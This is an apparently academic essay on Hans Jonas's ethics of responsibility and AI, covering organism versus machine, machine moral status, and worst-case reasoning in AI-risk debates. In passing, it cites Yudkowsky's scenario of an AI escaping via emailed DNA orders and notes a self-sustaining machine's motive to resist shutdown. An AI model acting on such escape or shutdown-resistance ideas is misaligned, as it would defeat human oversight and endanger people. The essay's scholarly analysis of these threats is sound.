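Bernd Carsten Stahl came to AI ethics from responsible innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* (2021), he bases his account on human flourishing, an idea with roots in Aristotle, and treats AI as an ecosystem of many actors. Porter and colleagues cite his work for the point that new responsibilities must fit into a complex network of existing ones. This argument does not depend on Jonas. People can advance flourishing by degrees, so Stahl can ask whether better medical diagnosis makes up for some loss of privacy. Jonas's imperative sets only a lower limit and would be of little help with that choice.

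### What a living thing has at stake

Care makes sense only if things can go well or badly for the one who receives it. Jonas thought things could go well or badly for every organism but not for any machine. He worked out his reasons in essays on biology, which he collected in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), well before he wrote about responsibility.

A living cell turns much of what it takes in into its own parts, while its old parts break down and leave. A car, by contrast, burns fuel without making it part of the engine. After a while most of the cell's original matter has gone, yet it is still the same cell. Jonas concluded that an organism has a certain freedom from its matter, because it is never identical with the particular molecules it consists of. This freedom comes with constant need, because the organism must keep finding new matter or die.

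An organism therefore has to keep itself in existence, and it can fail at any time. Jonas thought this gave even the simplest organism an interest in continuing to exist, which makes food good for it and poison bad. A purely mathematical observer would see a cell only as a complicated pattern of moving molecules. Jonas argued that we can recognise more in it because we are living bodies and have felt need ourselves. This is the most doubtful step in his argument, since our experience of hunger is weak evidence that anything matters to a bacterium.

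Jonas used this account against cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had proposed that behaviour is purposeful if it is directed towards a goal, and they emphasised behaviour that feedback corrects. A homing torpedo, which detects its target's position and adjusts its course, is purposeful in this sense.

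Jonas replied in a 1953 essay that serving a purpose is different from having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking a ship. It makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits, and a hit destroys it. A torpedo has sensors, a motor and a connection between them. An animal also has desire or fear, which comes from its needs and gives it a reason to act on what it senses. Jonas added that a machine still exists when someone turns it off, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps functioning.

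Some organisms blur that last contrast. Tardigrades, for example, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, then revive when they get wet. Jonas could answer that they must resume metabolism to go on living, but their dormancy still makes the difference from a machine on standby less sharp than he suggested.

### Enactive AI and the functionalist reply

Supporters of the enactive approach hold that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, and they have made Jonas's account of metabolism part of a research programme. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke use that account to argue that giving an AI system a body is not enough to make anything meaningful to it. A robot may learn to avoid walls because its designers penalise collisions, but the collisions matter to the designers and not to the robot.

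Froese and Ziemke set two requirements for an artificial agent with a perspective of its own. The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, as a cell builds the membrane that keeps its chemistry together. Self-maintenance alone would not let a system tell better from worse, because it either succeeds or fails. They therefore add adaptivity, the ability to detect an approaching breakdown and act in time to prevent it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it starves meets both requirements.

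Engineers cannot install these properties directly. A designer who programs a low-battery threshold has decided what counts as trouble for the robot, and the robot remains intact if the battery runs out. Froese and Ziemke conclude that designers should create conditions in which a self-maintaining system could emerge. This argument depends on Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines, because without it a robot with sensors and a battery might seem to have everything it needs. Language models are even further than robots from meeting the first requirement, since their parameters can sit unchanged in storage for years.

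Functionalists reject the whole approach because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a particular causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that damage causes and that makes a creature withdraw from its source and avoid it later. If electronic parts can play that role, a machine can be in pain, and metabolism is merely how evolution happened to give animals their goals. Metabolism does not seem sufficient for feeling either, because plants metabolise and probably feel nothing.

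Functionalists can also point to a patient in intensive care who is kept alive largely by machines and can suffer as much as anyone. A follower of Jonas would answer that the patient's cells are still metabolising, but it is then unclear why the activity of cells should settle whether a person suffers.

Functionalism also has a well-known difficulty. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China exchanging signals so as to reproduce the organisation of a brain. It is hard to believe that the nation would then feel pain, even though it would have all the right functional roles. Jonas's torpedo example seems to show that having a purpose requires more than feedback, but it does not show that the missing requirement is metabolism.

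### Machines with needs of their own

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) that engineers should build vulnerable robots. In homeostasis, a body keeps its internal state within the range it needs to survive. Engineers normally try to make robots tough, but Man and Damasio suggest soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot can detect damage to its body and act to keep itself in working order. Its internal states could then guide its behaviour as feelings guide ours.

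This would bring a machine closer to adaptivity but would not by itself meet Jonas's standard, because a robot that protects its skin still does not make that skin from what it takes in. That gap may not matter to a functionalist, but for Jonas it would mean that the robot's needs still came from its makers.

Even a robot with real needs would not automatically be able to bear responsibility. Jonas reserved responsibility for beings that can understand what is at stake for others and choose what to do about it. A bacterium, for example, has needs but no duties. Porter and colleagues reach the same conclusion about current AI systems without mentioning metabolism, arguing that these systems are not voluntary actors because they cannot choose not to act as they do.

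Needs matter more directly to whether people could owe a machine anything. If nothing can go well or badly for a machine, switching it off does not wrong it, though doing so may harm people who depend on it. If engineers built a machine that had to sustain itself, Jonas's view that purposes are good in themselves would seem to give it at least a slight claim on us, like that of a simple organism. A machine that could also suffer would have a much stronger claim. Its makers would then have a responsibility somewhat like the one Jonas ascribes to parents, since they would have brought a needy being into existence. This is a reason to hesitate before building such a machine, particularly since a machine that needs to keep running also has a motive to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

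Jonas also appears in recent work on whether AI could be conscious, though not for his account of the organism. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) cite him once, alongside the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, to support their claim that humans have an innate right to put their own interests, survival and flourishing first. They infer that human interests should prevail over those of possibly conscious AI systems whenever the two conflict.

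This fits Jonas only loosely. He put the continuation of humanity first, but he argued for it as a duty that humanity was not free to give up, rather than a right that people could decide not to use. He also found value in the purposes of other living things, so he would not have based their treatment on human interests alone.

Zhou and colleagues recommend treating AI systems as non-conscious until broad scientific agreement and a formal legal process establish otherwise. Until then, they say, researchers need not worry about hurting AI systems on the grounds that they might be conscious. In their view, even a system that proved to be conscious would not automatically get the rights of an animal, and by default people could terminate it. They accept that cruelty to humanlike robots may be wrong, but only because of its effects on human character and society.

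They doubt that ordinary ideas of harm apply to silicon systems, and they mention theories on which consciousness depends on the biochemistry of neurons. Jonas's account of the organism would have given them a further argument that concerns harm more directly, which is that a machine, unlike an organism, has no existence that it must maintain or lose. But this argument would make a machine's status depend on how the machine keeps itself going, so the argument could count in favour of some future machines.

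Zhou and colleagues also apply the precautionary principle to risks to human society. They imagine an emergency in which operators delay shutting down a faulty system because campaigners have called shutdown a violation of its rights. Attributing consciousness too early does carry this risk. But if machines could be conscious, the worst forecast would also include unrecognised suffering among very large numbers of them, and precaution would then be a reason to protect them as well.

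## The heuristics of fear in arguments about AI risk

The most direct use of Jonas's heuristics of fear in the debate about AI is to argue for stopping AI development. In *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, Henriques (2025) uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who wants an indefinite worldwide moratorium on the most powerful systems.

### Henriques's defence of a moratorium

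In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people had signed it by mid-June. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the institute was asking for too little. In *TIME* magazine that month, he argued that the danger begins when AI becomes more intelligent than humans, and that developers might cross this threshold without noticing. He expected that building such an AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He thought that making such systems safe could take at least thirty years, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

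Yudkowsky therefore proposed shutting down the large computer clusters that train AI, limiting the computing power anyone may use for training, and tracking the sale of the necessary chips. International agreements would stop the work from moving elsewhere, and governments would enforce them by bombing data centres if necessary.

Henriques says he lacks the technical competence to judge the forecast. He argues from Jonas instead, and his argument has three premises:

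1. Jonas's imperative of responsibility is binding.
2. People should judge a new technology by his heuristics of fear, so the bad forecast takes priority over the good one.
3. There is a real possibility that AI will destroy humanity.

He concludes that its development should stop, even though the danger is only a possible one.

Henriques takes the imperative as an axiom, as Jonas does early in the book. He finds it convincing because anyone who has looked after a child knows the concern behind it, and he thinks this concern should naturally extend to the most distant generations. Jonas was less optimistic, so he made fear for distant people a duty. But Henriques's argument does not depend on concern for distant generations, since the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes would kill people alive now.

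Henriques and Yudkowsky differ on the more important claim, that AI might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is the likely outcome, whereas Henriques's argument requires only that it be possible. Henriques cites a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 10%, but his conclusion does not depend on that figure. He can therefore appeal to readers who find Yudkowsky's forecast far-fetched, and he supports Yudkowsky's policy without showing that the forecast is right.

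Henriques adds that wrongly dismissing AI's critics would do more harm than wrongly dismissing its enthusiasts. If the critics are right and development continues, everyone dies and later generations never exist. If the enthusiasts are right and the moratorium happens anyway, people lose only some technological progress and economic competition.

This comparison understates the harm a moratorium could do. An indefinite pause would delay any medical treatments that AI might have helped to find, and some patients would die waiting for them. Jonas could accept that loss, because he thought no benefit could justify staking humanity. He would find it harder to accept the danger of enforcement, because bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that also threatened humanity. Henriques mentions the air strikes when he summarises Yudkowsky, and remarks that the risks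 from AI and from nuclear weapons are connected, but he leaves the strikes out when he compares the two sides.

He is also less absolute than Jonas about how long the moratorium should last. In his abstract, he says development should be held back until there is enough data to set the bad forecasts aside. This is closer to the precautionary principle than to a permanent ban. But if Yudkowsky is right that the first failure would be the last, it is hard to see how anyone could safely collect that data.

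### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that deploying an AI system has a 99% chance of a benefit scored at +100 and a 1% chance of a catastrophe for humanity scored at −1,000, while holding it back brings a guaranteed +10. The expected value of deployment is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so someone who maximises expected value will deploy. Jonas's ban on staking humanity's existence forbids deployment, because it applies even when the chance of catastrophe is only 1%.

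With the same scores, expected value also favours restraint once the chance of catastrophe is above about 8.2%. At 10%, the median in the survey that Henriques cites, deployment has an expected value of −10. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't need Jonas's ban, since expected value already gives anyone who thinks extinction likely a reason to stop. The ban makes a difference for people who think a catastrophe unlikely, or who think nobody can estimate its probability.

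An absolute ban on taking a 1% risk for a large benefit seems less excessive if the decision keeps coming back. If each new generation of AI systems carries an independent 1% risk of extinction, humanity has slightly less than an even chance of surviving 69 of them. Jonas worried about this kind of accumulation, which people easily miss when they judge each step separately.

Now suppose restraint has a 0.5% chance of the same catastrophe, perhaps because a less careful developer goes ahead, or because a pandemic arrives that the AI system could have stopped. Otherwise it still brings +10, so its expected value falls to 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95.

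| Rule | If restraint is safe | If restraint carries a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Deploy (89 against 10) | Deploy (89 against 4.95) |
| Jonas's ban | Hold back | No choice, since it forbids both |
| Minimise the chance of catastrophe | Hold back (0% against 1%) | Hold back (0.5% against 1%) |

The ban alone no longer determines which option to take. A follower of Jonas could add the rule in the last row, which still forbids trading humanity's survival for benefits. But this rule requires people to compare probabilities, which Jonas doubted they could do. It could also favor building the system. If restraint carried a 2% risk, deployment would be safer, and it might count as one of the desperate measures Jonas was willing to allow against a greater evil.

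Henriques could say that AI is far more likely than a moratorium to end humanity. That may well be true, but it is a claim about probability, and he meant his argument to work without such claims.

The same difficulty arose in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Jonas's ban would permit the next model only if the wait removed the threat to humanity. But if stopping altogether would leave the field to more reckless developers, stopping and continuing are both risky, and the ban doesn't determine which to choose.

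### Jonas, Parfit and the size of the future

Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, tries to combine Jonas's ethics with the kind of calculation that his ban rules out. Moreta Reyes takes the obligation to future generations from Jonas and a way to reason about it from the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

Moreta Reyes draws on Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose one energy policy causes a climate disaster in 200 years and another prevents it. The choice of policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after 200 years the people alive under one policy will be entirely different from those alive under the other. Victims of the disaster cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. Parfit's solution is to ask which outcome is worse, regardless of who lives in it. Moreta Reyes infers that extinction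 is the worst catastrophe, because it destroys all the value the future could have contained.

He discusses the heuristics of fear in one sentence, describing it as advice to pay disproportionate attention to the worst scenarios. He then turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future. By that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation.

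Jonas's approach and this calculation both make preventing extinction very important, but they can lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of ending humanity and a 99% chance of doubling the number of people who will ever live. Someone who counts future lives should take the gamble, since it nearly doubles the expected total, but Jonas's ban forbids it. Many enthusiasts promise that AI will bring an enormous and flourishing future, and that promise could justify the risk on Moreta Reyes's approach but not on Jonas's.

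Jonas needed Parfit less than the essay suggests. He thought the duty was owed to the idea of humanity and not to particular future people, so it did not matter to him that different policies produce different people. Parfit was uneasy about simply adding up well-being, because this can rank a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, happy one.

The essay departs furthest from Jonas on what should survive. Moreta Reyes asks whether the aim is to preserve *Homo sapiens* or to spread consciousness in any form, and he argues that an ethics of the future cannot be only about preservation. Jonas's ban protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence, so replacing humans with any number of happy machines would violate it.

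### Slow effects and the burden of proof

Jonas himself worried less about sudden catastrophes than about slow ones. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, quotes his view that the "slow incremental" apocalypse of pollution and exhausted resources would be much harder to prevent than nuclear war. People can decide not to use nuclear weapons, but industrial societies would have to change their whole way of life to stop the slow damage.

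The German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald applies this side of Jonas to AI. In a lecture abstract, *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, he starts from Jonas's point that technology poses the greatest ethical problem when it works, because it then spreads and people notice its unintended effects only gradually. Jonas had the global environment in mind, while Grunwald is concerned with democracy, social cohesion, the labour market, individuality and how humans see themselves. In *Understanding the Digital Transformation*, his example is dependence on digital infrastructure. It grows over many years and makes societies steadily more vulnerable to a sudden breakdown.

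A moratorium suits a danger with a threshold, such as the superhuman AI Yudkowsky warns about. The effects Grunwald describes have no obvious threshold, because no single chatbot would end democracy. They are also hard to measure, and some may be reversible, so it is unclear when they would threaten "genuine" human life and trigger Jonas's ban. Jonas's method of imagining the worst is more useful here than his ban. Someone who recoils at the thought of a parliament that merely approves laws drafted by machines learns that they want citizens and politicians to do the arguing themselves, and can watch for signs that such argument is disappearing.

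Malte Rehbein, who works on digital methods in the humanities, uses Jonas to ask who should bear the burden of proof. In *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a 2018 article for the German computer professionals' association FIfF, he criticises the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 rules that came out of a 2017 conference in California. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the participants agreed to it. Rehbein notes that the final list opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but does not ban the weapons. He objects that a small minority could block a ban under this procedure, and would instead require 90% agreement to permit such weapons.

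The starting point can decide the result. If 60% of people wanted a ban, the Asilomar procedure would leave autonomous weapons legal, while Rehbein's would leave them illegal. But Rehbein goes too far in inferring that the signatories have nothing against these weapons, since a ban that 85% of them supported would also be missing from the list.

Rehbein's proposal, which he connects to the precautionary principle, is milder than Jonas's ban. A milder rule seems reasonable for autonomous weapons, which can do terrible harm without putting humanity as a whole at stake. Rehbein also thinks Jonas's approach is limited because it can identify a future to avoid but not one to build. He wants people to negotiate a charter of what human life should be like and revise it as their views change.

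### Does any imaginable disaster count?

Ferguson objects to Jonas himself, but most critics of worst-case thinking about AI are not criticizing Jonas. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, so researchers should ask how plausible these futures are and examine the conditions that would have to hold first. They searched for papers in September 2024, so the review does not cover research on the more capable systems that have appeared since.

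The objection is serious for Henriques because he requires only that a catastrophe be possible. Someone else could imagine an asteroid that only a superhuman AI could deflect, and the ban would then forbid both building AI and not building it.

A follower of Jonas can reply that a scenario should count only if it comes with a mechanism that experts can examine. Jonas wanted forecasts to draw on the best available science. Yudkowsky does offer a mechanism, in which an AI system confined to the internet could build artificial organisms by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Biologists can check whether laboratories would fill such an order and what anyone could make with the proteins.

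This reply excludes the most arbitrary disasters, but it makes the ban depend on judging how plausible a scenario is, and Jonas did not say how plausible it has to be. A scenario need not be accurate if it only helps people discover what they value, but a decision to close a whole industry needs much better evidence.

### Is fear a poor guide?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that frightened people often neglect probability. When an outcome is vivid and terrible, they respond to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He criticized the precautionary principle, which he thought gave no guidance in its strong form because every option usually carries risks. But he accepted a narrower rule for avoiding catastrophes whose probability nobody knows, so he is closer to Jonas than his criticism of fear suggests.

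STIAS's *What is a Rational Response to Catastrophic Risk?* (2025), a project description from an institute for advanced study in South Africa, uses Jonas to answer this kind of criticism. It argues that the usual rules of cost-benefit analysis also fail when the possible loss is catastrophic, that ordinary people's rules of thumb can sometimes be more reliable, and that fear may therefore be a necessary part of a rational response. The claim about cost-benefit analysis is plausible, but the description gives no example of a catastrophic risk for which fear was a better guide than analysis.

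Ferguson defends the more limited claim that Jonas's duty to fear makes sense, arguing that although people cannot feel afraid on command, they can direct their imagination. He draws on Aristotle, who thought that fear makes distant dangers seem closer and makes people deliberate. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash at a junction can recall it when approaching the junction again, and drive more carefully as a result.

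This does not answer Sunstein, because people can also frighten themselves about the wrong thing. The driver knows which junction is dangerous, but the dispute about AI is largely about where the danger lies. Ferguson's own objections to Jonas include that fear is unreliable and that it tends to paralyse people or drive them to despair. He also asks who should be afraid, how much, and whether children should be afraid too. He says it is not his task to defend Jonas on these points.

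Henriques tries to avoid the problem of paralysis by distinguishing *temor*, an active concern that leads people to take responsibility, from *medo*, a fear that paralyses them. The distinction is clear enough, but a writer who warns that everyone may die cannot choose whether readers will feel *temor* or *medo*.

A better reply to Sunstein is that Jonas wanted people to cultivate fear of dangers that they feel too little. Probability neglect mostly concerns dangers that are already vivid. Films have made hostile AI vivid, so people may need less imagination to fear it than to fear the gradual changes that concern Grunwald.

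### Does the worst case distract from present harms?

Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the social effects of automated systems, object that imagined catastrophes take attention and money away from the harm AI already does. Their examples in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* include algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of the workers who train AI. They blame longtermism, which they define as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. On this view, if a 1% chance of disaster affects almost endless generations, the expected harm outweighs any harm to people living now. They add that the 1% usually comes from a poll of expert opinion, not a measured frequency.

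Müller and Spielkamp also argue that neglecting present harms could be dangerous in the long run, because human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against existential threats.

Their criticism applies well to Moreta Reyes, who relies on such calculations. It applies less well to Jonas, because he did not multiply anything by the number of future people. His ban is more like a human right, since it rules out certain actions regardless of their benefits. A government could obey the ban by refusing to license a dangerous system and still spend its whole AI budget on preventing discrimination.

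A moratorium would also need treaties, inspectors and years of political effort, which would leave less for other problems. More seriously, Jonas's ban overrides present rights that conflict with it. If governments could enforce a moratorium only by closely monitoring everyone who owned powerful computers, Jonas would probably have accepted the monitoring. Ferguson quotes him as saying that physical survival could justify "a temporary absence of freedom", and an indefinite moratorium might make that absence long.
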